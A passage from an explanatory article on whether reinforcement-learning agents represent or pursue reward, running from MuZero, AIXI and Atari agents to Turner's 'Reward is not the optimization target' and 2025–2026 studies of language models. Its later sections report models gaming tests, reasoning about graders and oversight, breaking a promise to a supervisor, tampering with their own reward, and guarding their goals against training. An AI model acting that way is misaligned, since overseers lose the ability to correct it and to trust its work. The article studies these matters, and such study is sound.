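MuZero, in contrast, uses predicted rewards to plan every move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained it on all 57 Atari games and the three board games in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. On Atari, its input is the last 32 colour screens and the last 32 actions, with no past rewards.

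MuZero first turns this input into a list of numbers that represents the current situation. Given a situation and an action, one part of its network predicts the immediate reward and the numbers for the next situation. Another part takes a situation and outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the return from there on. MuZero can therefore try out sequences of moves without playing them in the game. It tries 50 before each real choice and keeps a running average of the estimated return from each possible move.

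To choose the first imagined move, it scores each action:

score = average return so far + 1.25 × probability × √(total tries) ÷ (1 + tries of this action)

MuZero rescales the average returns to a range of 0 to 1, and the 1.25 approximates a factor that hardly changes during a search this short. Suppose the search in Breakout has tried left three times and right six times. Left has an average of 0.8 and a probability of 0.5, so its score is 0.8 + 1.25 × 0.5 × 3 ÷ 4 = 1.27. Right has an average of 0.9 and a probability of 0.3, so its score is 1.06. MuZero tries left again because it has explored that move less.

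Suppose the model predicts a reward of 0 for moving left. MuZero then picks a follow-up move that it hasn't tried from there, and the model predicts a reward of 7, for a top-row brick, and a return of 10 after that. With MuZero's discount of 0.997, the estimate for the whole sequence is:

0 + 0.997 × 7 + 0.997² × 10 = 16.9

If the average return for left was 14.0 over three tries, it now rises to 14.7 over four. After 50 such sequences, MuZero makes a real move, favouring the actions it tried most often.

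The 7 in this calculation is MuZero's prediction of the reward for a single move, which DQN never predicts. MuZero also keeps the size of each reward instead of clipping it. For training, it shrinks rewards with a formula that turns 7 into about 1.84 and 1 into about 0.42, and it reverses the formula before it plans.

MuZero's reward predictions come from its weights, so with frozen weights it would keep predicting 7 points for a top-row brick after someone had changed the payoff. Its internal state only has to support predictions of rewards, returns and good moves. It doesn't have to match anything in the game, so the design doesn't require the model to represent the score counter or any other source of the reward.

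The trained agent also played Atari well with almost no planning. Schrittwieser and colleagues ran it with a single imagined sequence per move, which amounts to picking moves from the network's action probabilities alone. They suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of the search during training.

### Telling the network how much to score

Some agents receive a target for future reward. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019) proposes a network whose inputs include the current reward, the total reward it should collect, and the time it has to do so. The network learns which actions lead to a given total instead of predicting rewards. If an agent once scored 5 points in 20 steps from some situation, its moves are a correct example of how to "score 5 points in 20 steps" from there, even if a better player would have scored 50.

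The Decision Transformer, published in 2021, applied a similar idea to Atari. It was a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, trained on recordings of a DQN playing four games, including Breakout and Seaquest. At each step, the network received the recent screens and actions, along with the total reward still to be collected. The program set this target at the start and subtracted each reward as it arrived. If the target in Breakout was 90, breaking a 1-point brick reduced it to 89, so the network could in principle infer its last reward from the change.

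A network with a target input could play for a low score, as Lake and colleagues' human Frostbite player can, if its recordings included enough bad play. This makes it hard to describe the network as wanting reward. It has an explicit number for its return, but whoever runs the program supplies that number, and the network treats a target of 10 the same way as a target of 90.

### AIXI

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. At each step it receives a pair, an observation and a reward, so the reward is part of what it perceives. It considers every computer program that could have produced all the observations and rewards so far in response to its actions. Each program then predicts what would follow from a plan, including the rewards. AIXI values the plan as:

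value = sum over programs of 2^(−length of the program in bits) × total reward that the program predicts

AIXI's plan can depend on what it observes along the way, and it adds up reward until a fixed future step. It gives shorter programs more weight, so it favors simple explanations.

Suppose only two programs fit the past, one of 100 bits and one of 102, so the shorter one gets four times the weight. The shorter program predicts 3 points for going left and the longer one predicts 11, which gives a weighted average of 4.6. Both predict 4 points for going right, so AIXI goes left.

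The programs AIXI uses to model its environment must predict rewards as well as observations, and they can model different sources of reward. In one program, reward might come from breaking bricks, and in another, from a counter that normally goes up when a brick breaks. If the programs with the most weight predicted more reward from tampering with the counter than from breaking bricks, AIXI would tamper with it.

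Nobody can run AIXI, because no computer could check every possible program. Researchers' approximations of it played much simpler games than Atari's. AIXI pursues reward by definition, so it is a useful comparison for agents that only receive reward.

### Receiving reward without seeking it

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that a network can use reward purely as information. The network had five pulls on eleven arms. One arm paid 5, nine arms paid 1, and the position of the 5 changed every episode. The eleventh arm paid between 0.1 and 1, and its payoff indicated which arm paid 5. For example, a payoff of 0.2 meant the second arm.

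The network learned to pull the eleventh arm first and then the 5-point arm four times. This earns 20.55 on average, while trying the other arms one by one until finding the 5-point arm would earn about 11. A first payoff of 0.1 was as useful as one of 1, because it gave the position of the 5-point arm just as precisely.

An agent that wanted reward would also choose this strategy, so the result doesn't rule out wanting. It does show that an agent can react to a reward input without treating high numbers as good. Training had reinforced whatever behaviour raised the total over five pulls, and in this game that meant using one of the payoffs as a code.

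A better test would separate the number on the reward input from the reward used in training, which were the same in all of these experiments. If researchers froze a bandit network and added an arm that sent a 1 to its reward input but gave no actual reward, the network would probably keep pulling that arm, because a 1 had always been a cue to stay. It would do this whether it sought the signal for its own sake or had only learned the rule. Distinguishing these two possibilities would take a new way of producing the signal that no learned rule covers, such as the loose counter on the woman's machine.

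The recurrent network also falls short of the rats in the devaluation test, because it changes its behaviour only after it has received the new payoffs from its own actions.

### How far the claim about the era holds

| Agent | Played Atari | Past reward as a network input | Separate prediction of the next reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | yes | no | no |
| IMPALA, Atari version | yes | no | no |
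| RL² | no | yes | no |
| UNREAL | yes | yes | yes, for training only |
| R2D2 | yes | yes | no |
| Agent57 | yes | yes | no |
| MuZero | yes | no | yes, to plan moves |
| Decision Transformer | yes | only through the remaining target | no |

DQN and the standard A3C and PPO networks take only the screen as input, so they do not receive their own reward. UNREAL was already an exception in 2016, and later exceptions include some of the strongest agents of the period. R2D2 beat the human benchmark on 52 of the 57 games and MuZero on 51, before Agent57 beat it on all of them.

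These agents change the claim much less if a representation of reward means a concept of reward as something to seek for its own sake. Their designers gave them reward inputs or reward predictions because these improved learning or planning, and they measured the agents' scores, not what the networks were pursuing.

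## The 2022 argument that reward is not the optimization target, and the agents it assumed

The designers of the Atari agents measured scores, so they rarely had to ask what their networks were trying to get. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner asked that question about more capable agents. Turner argued against the common expectation that an AI system trained with reward will, once it is clever enough, want the reward itself and try to take control of whatever produces it. Researchers call this wireheading.

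Turner's essay makes two claims. The first is that reward shapes the network during training, rather than telling the agent which outcomes are good. DQN fits this description well, since reward reaches its weights only as part of an error. The second claim is that trained agents won't come to care mainly about their reward signal. This doesn't follow from the way reward enters training, so it needs its own argument.

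### Trash, a button and a blue wall

The argument has four steps:

1. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it.
2. Early in training, those computations are about things in the agent's surroundings, and none of them is about reward.
3. Training therefore builds goals about those things first.
4. By the time the agent understands reward, it already has these goals, and they give it reasons to avoid being changed.

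In Turner's example, a person trains an AI to tidy up by pressing a reward button whenever the AI puts trash in a trash can. While the AI works, its network is processing information about trash and how to pick it up, so each press strengthens rules such as "if there is trash in the middle of the picture, grab it". Later, the AI learns that the button causes the reward and considers pressing it. Turner argues that it would have no reason to do so. Pressing the button would make the AI more likely to press it again, but its training has not reinforced choosing actions for that effect.

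Turner thinks the word "reward" makes the plan sound more attractive than it is, because it suggests pleasure, and replaces it with "cognition-updater".

One objection is that the AI could think early on, "If I put this away, I'll get a reward", and that the reward would then strengthen this thought. Turner answers that in a blue room the AI could just as well think, "If I put this away, the wall will be blue", and nobody worries about training an AI that is obsessed with blue walls. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the wall is blue whatever the AI does, while the reward depends on putting the trash away, so a thought about reward would help the AI predict what happens. But an agent with no concept of reward can't have that thought, and Turner had this kind of agent in mind.

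Turner accepts that reward strengthens thoughts about reward if the agent already has them. Someone who eats pizza while thinking how rewarding it will be strengthens that thought, and could gradually come to act for the sake of reward. So the argument depends heavily on what the agent is already thinking when it first receives reward.

Turner also disputes the common argument that training should produce agents that pursue reward because it selects agents for high reward. Turner replies that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but didn't produce humans who care mainly about that. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always goes with reward. If an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours agents that seek reward, agents that seek the goal and agents that seek red things.

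The last step is that an AI can act to preserve its current goals. An AI that wants trash put away can predict that pressing the button would turn it into an AI that wants to press buttons, so it leaves the button alone because otherwise the trash would stay on the floor. Turner suggests that people avoid addictive drugs for much the same reason, because they care about other things and can see that the drugs would make them stop caring about those things.

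If the AI presses the button by accident before it can foresee the consequences, the reward will strengthen pressing. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI understands what the button does. The argument therefore assumes an agent that knows nothing about reward at first and a great deal about it later. A DQN meets only the first condition, since nothing suggests that its network ever learned where its rewards came from.

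Turner predicts in the essay that intelligent agents will probably care about reward a little, and says that nobody can rule out agents that care about it a lot, because some people do.

### A definition with no representation in it

Turner defines a reward optimizer by its choices. It is an agent that gets lots of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, it would rather get the reward for eating pizza without the pizza than eat the pizza without the reward. Turner states that such an agent need not explicitly represent reward or search for ways to get it, so his conclusion is not about whether an agent represents reward.

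Turner's discussion of value iteration shows how this could happen. Value iteration keeps a table with an estimated return for each situation, and repeatedly updates each entry using the reward and the entries for the situations that can come next. DQN's learning target uses the same idea. Under certain conditions, the table provably ends up giving the best possible policy.

Suppose an agent can earn 0.05 at every step by staying at home, while a drug 500 steps away gives a single reward of 1,000. With γ at 0.99, staying is worth 5 and travelling is worth about 6.6, so the finished table will send the agent to the drug. The table contains only numbers, with no concept of reward, but its policy would count as a reward optimizer under Turner's definition if the policy made such choices reliably.

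Turner answers that the proofs don't apply to real agents, because they require the agent to try everything, and an agent that did so in the real world would soon kill itself. An Atari agent only loses a game when it makes a fatal mistake. But it sees a tiny fraction of the possible screens, and its network estimates values for screens it has never seen, so the proofs don't guarantee that DQN will learn the best policy either.

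The definition is also hard to apply to Atari. An agent can choose between reward and the task only if the two are separate, and in ALE the reward defines the task. The boat that circled for points instead of finishing its race comes close to meeting the definition, because its designers had a separate task in mind. But a frozen network would keep circling even if the points stopped, so its behaviour wouldn't reliably follow the reward.

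The lack of a concept of reward supports Turner's prediction but isn't part of it. One can accept that DQN had no such concept and still ask whether a DQN-like learner would behave like a reward optimizer given enough experience.

### The learner behind the essay

In a list of anticipated questions near the end, Turner addresses whether the choice of algorithm matters. Turner says the analysis started with "model-free actor-based approaches", which train a policy directly, as REINFORCE and PPO do. Turner had also considered a few model-based designs and expected the main lessons to hold for them, though the choice of design might substantially affect which goals develop.

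The same answer contains two reservations that became more important later. In one, Turner says that starting from a pretrained language model, a network trained to predict text before any reinforcement learning, would change the agent's initial computations "in a way which I have not yet tried to analyze".

The other reservation is that training on varied tasks could favor thinking about reward. If an agent learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, each skill gets stronger only on its own tasks, but thinking about reward could help with all of them. Most Atari agents trained a new network for each game, so that habit had little chance to develop. Turner adds that wanting reward would still be only one of several motives that could produce the same choices.

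Turner narrowed the essay's claims twice after publishing it. Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022, Turner wrote that this isn't true of reinforcement learning in general, and changed the text to say that reward strengthens certain kinds of action in certain kinds of situation. In September 2023, Turner added a note that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, including PPO and REINFORCE.

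DQN is model-free but doesn't use a policy gradient. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had written that deep reinforcement learning typically uses gradient descent to find policies that achieve a lot of reward. Turner replied, "This describes vanilla PG [policy gradient] but not DQN."

A policy-gradient update adjusts the weights in the direction that, on average, increases the return. A DQN update reduces the error in a Q-value, and this can make play worse. Suppose that in Breakout the true return is 2.0 for moving left and 1.9 for moving right, and the network estimates 2.6 and 1.9. It correctly moves left. Then a few noisy targets pull the estimate for left down to 1.85. The squared error for left falls from 0.36 to about 0.02, but the network now moves right and gets a lower return.

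So a DQN agent starts without a concept of reward, but it doesn't use the kind of algorithm that the essay analysed. An A3C or PPO agent that starts with random weights and plays Atari from the screen also lacks a concept of reward at the start, and it does use that kind of algorithm.

### Would training find reward-seeking anyway?

Christiano agreed that learned policies probably aren't purely optimizing anything. But he argued that once a system understands the world well, a policy like "select actions that I expect would lead to reward" will tend to beat one like "try to complete the task", so gradient descent should favour it over time. The reward-seeking policy could do better whenever the reward differs even slightly from the intended task.

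Steve Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, thought it important that no real agent explores everything it could do. Christiano replied that incomplete exploration would lead an agent to want the task instead of reward only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which he called "an extremely strong condition". Byrnes answered that early rewards matter a great deal. Reward and task completion go together in the first examples, so an agent might come to want either or both. If it ends up wanting mostly the task and understands its own training, it may avoid experiences that would change what it wants.

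Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, found this less plausible if reward always differs slightly from the task. An AI trained on human ratings, for example, can almost always get slightly higher ratings by working out which answer the human will rate highest.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether the agent ever reasons about reward at all. Suppose a network uses one of two strategies on each task. Reasoning about reward earns 1.00 on average, and simply doing the task earns 0.98. If p is the share of tasks on which it reasons about reward, then under REINFORCE:

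average change in the log-odds of reasoning about reward = step size × p × (1 − p) × 0.02

With a step size of 1, and assuming that every update is exactly average, a network that starts at 1% takes about 5,400 updates to reach 50%, and one that starts at 0.01% takes about 500,000. A network that starts at zero never reaches 50%, however much better the strategy is.

Real networks don't choose between two labelled strategies, and learning on one task affects their behavior on others, so a strategy can appear without the network ever having used it. Still, the calculation explains how both sides could be right about different agents. Christiano was describing a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world, which would presumably think about reward at least occasionally. An Atari network that starts with random weights has no such thoughts for training to strengthen.

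Wei Dai, another commenter, suggested how such thoughts might begin in an agent that receives its reward as an input, as UNREAL and R2D2 did. A curious agent might wonder what this number was, notice that it depended on its own behaviour, and consider whether to try to increase it. Even if the agent decided not to, Dai thought that training would push it towards trying, because agents that tried would get more reward.

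Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner inspired the essay, replied that the training method isn't that clever. If the agent never acts on a yes, a yes never leads to reward, so the method has nothing to strengthen. Another commenter, Matthew Gray, disagreed and thought training would still push the weights that determine how strongly the agent seeks reward toward seeking it more. UNREAL and R2D2 don't resolve this, because they only played games in which attending to the reward input offered little advantage.

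The idea that an AI would protect its early goals also met resistance. Daniel Filan wrote a story that Turner accepted as a plausible version of the argument. In it, an AI trained on human approval first becomes honest. It later realises that tricking people would also win approval, but avoids doing so because it doesn't want training to make it deceptive.

Filan then doubted the story, arguing that in a complicated environment, training also strengthens the habit of trying new things in case they turn out well, which pushes agents towards whatever gets the most reward. Turner thought the habit would become more selective over time, so that agents would avoid experiments likely to change their goals for the worse.

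### Was the point new?

Some of the most detailed criticism came from people who agreed with much of the essay, including Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote "Risks from Learned Optimization", a 2019 paper about trained systems that develop goals of their own. Van Merwijk thought the paper already contained Turner's basic point. Hubinger said the paper was extremely explicit that nobody knows how to get an agent that really optimizes a specified reward function.

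Turner replied that the essay argued both that wireheading is improbable and that a reward function isn't a goal at all, whereas the 2019 paper calls it the "base objective". Van Merwijk considered this a matter of terminology, because the paper's account of deceptive AI makes sense only if training strengthens computations that already exist. Hubinger added that calling reward an objective is reasonable in cases such as AIXI, which by definition maximizes reward.

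Turner also reported that some people who called the point obvious or already known kept making the same mistake. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, often had to explain the point too.

Richard Ngo, who had made a related argument before, proposed separating what the learning algorithm optimizes from what the resulting policy optimizes. The algorithm can optimize reward even if the policy does not. The same distinction applies to DQN's learner and its network, and it resolves much of the dispute about the essay's title.

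### Learners inside learners

Gwern Branwen objects that the essay's conclusion doesn't hold even for the policy-gradient methods it covers, because a model-free method can train a network that works like a model-based learner. Branwen's example is the recurrent network that switched arms in the bandit, which Branwen says optimizes reward even though the method that trained it contains no model of anything.

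Branwen compares this with evolution, which can't plan and has no model of the world. Evolution still produced people, who plan moves in Go because they want to win. So if a training method doesn't itself pursue reward, we can infer little from that about what the trained system pursues.

This is a serious objection to treating "model-free" as a guarantee, but it is weaker as evidence that such networks are reward optimizers in Turner's sense. In a bandit, pulling the right arm is the whole task, so the network never has to choose between the reward and the task. A short fixed rule could also do the network's job, and few people would say such a rule wants anything.

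Turner has since added that the deciding factor is probably how much of an agent's computation goes into searching for good outcomes while it runs. AIXI does nothing but search, so Turner expects it to pursue reward. Turner doesn't expect the same of a tree search guided by a network's estimates. MuZero uses roughly this kind of search, and it played Atari well even when it searched very little.

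### What Turner withdrew in 2025

By 2025, language models trained with reinforcement learning were often cheating on programming tasks, for example by writing code that returned the exact answers the tests expected. People asked Turner whether this disproved the 2022 essay. Turner answered in a 2025 essay that it didn't, because "reward hacking" covers two things. One is specification gaming, which includes cheats like these. The other is trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the code that calculates it. The 2022 essay was only about the second.

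Turner did withdraw one argument. In 2022, Turner had argued that seeking reward would have to become an agent's main goal early in training, when the agent doesn't yet know that reward exists. Turner now wrote that language models begin reinforcement learning already "literate". They have read about rewards, graders, and AI systems that chase them, so they can already be thinking about reward when they first receive it.

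Reward enters the training of a language model much as it entered REINFORCE. The model gets a written task and produces an answer, often after long written reasoning. A grader, which may be a set of software tests or another model, scores the answer. The learner then uses the score to make the words the model wrote more or less likely. The score is a number in the training program, and the model normally doesn't see it.

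But if the model's reasoning includes the sentence "there are probably hidden tests, so I should handle empty lists", and the answer passes, training makes the whole sequence more likely, including the part about hidden tests. The model had already learned the concept of a test from text, and the reward only strengthened its use.

| Agent | Training adjusts the policy directly | Concept of reward before reinforcement learning |
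|---|---|---|
| DQN | no | no |
| A3C or PPO on Atari | yes | no |
| Turner's tidying AI | yes | no |
| Language model trained with reward | usually | yes, from text |

Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than in 2022, partly because models may have learned from their training data that smart AIs seek reward, and may act that way themselves. But Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer spontaneously. A system would disprove this if it chose to get reward without doing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself. It must not have been told to maximize reward or trained on examples of doing so.

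As evidence, Turner cited "Sycophancy to Subterfuge", a 2024 experiment by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model on tasks it could game in increasingly serious ways, to see whether it would eventually alter its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because the models are much older than today's and were trained with far less reinforcement learning.

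### Language models that reason about graders

Newer models often write about how someone will score them. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* contrasts them with older systems, which usually found reward hacks by accident, as the boat that went in circles did.

In a March 2026 post on OpenAI's research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya traced this reasoning through part of the training of o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They examined a stretch of reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which o3 remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stretch included no alignment tasks. Broader reasoning about scoring and oversight also became more common on tests of ability. In some tasks it increased while the length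 of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

In one transcript, the model tried to work out which answer would "maximize final reward". It also increasingly used words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" for things outside the story it had been given. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya caution that it may be hard to tell whether such a model pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

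Written reasoning also doesn't show what causes the behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested the cause by changing what o3 believed about its grader, using saved copies of the model from early and late in the same kind of training.

The team wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, about a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while the company's leadership demands honesty. They trained one copy of the model to predict these documents and another to predict documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how AI models responded, so the model couldn't imitate an example.

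Then both copies took a programming test. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed that tool to finish the job. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Saved copy | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The team compared coding-style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, in log-odds, which aren't compressed near 0% and 100% as probabilities are. On that scale, the gap in the table grows from about 0.7 to 4.2. In these tests, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, while its preferences between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less.

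This is close to the devaluation test that a frozen DQN would fail. After the documents changed its beliefs, the late copy behaved differently without receiving any reward under the new rule. Describing a new scoring system to a DQN could not have this effect, because the DQN has no concept for the description to change. The comparison isn't exact, since the documents did change the model's weights.

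Højmark and colleagues list other limits. They studied one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and training on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. They did check the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified the right party. It also detected a much stronger preference for the grader in a model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. On one measure, the average shift towards the grader's wishes rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

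Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic probed Claude Fable 5 and found that it represented tasks that were easy to cheat on differently from other tasks, and that this difference grew during training. When the researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. The same kind of intervention on an Atari network would show whether it uses a representation of reward.

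Researchers still dispute what these findings show about motives. Turner argues that when a model writes "to get higher reward", the phrase could be a loose way of saying "to do well" or an imitation of how people write about AI. The model could also be pursuing reward as a means to another goal, or for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count the last two together, because either kind of model would follow its grader while the grader is monitoring it.

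*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned a wide range of cheating strategies and a slight drive to use them, but no general disposition to misbehave. That is closer to a collection of habits than a goal. The o3 results are harder to explain as fixed habits, because the late copy's behaviour changed with its beliefs about the grader.

The results also fall short of the standard that Turner set. In the promise test, the model that pleased the grader also finished the job, so it didn't have to choose between reward and the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, gives an example in which the two conflict. A user asked for a random odd number, and stray text next to the request suggested that a grader would reward even ones. The late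 copy answered 4, but this is one hand-picked transcript, and choosing an even number isn't an attempt to tamper with the reward signal. On tests designed to catch such behaviour, the two saved copies acted to satisfy a grader in about 40% of runs, below Turner's 70%.

Turner's 2022 argument required an agent to foresee how training would change it and act to prevent that. In October 2026, Apollo Research reported that the language model GLM-5.3 sometimes considers how its actions during training will shape its future behaviour. Like the tidying AI, such a model could in principle protect its goals, but these could include goals that its developers want to remove.

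Turner's later essay also proposes testing how much of this comes from pretraining text, by training a language model on text that doesn't mention AI, rewards or graders and then applying the usual reinforcement learning. If that model also came to seek reward, it would have had to develop the concept of reward during reinforcement learning, which nobody has shown in an Atari agent. If it didn't, the difference between DQN and today's models would lie mainly in what they had learned before reinforcement learning began.
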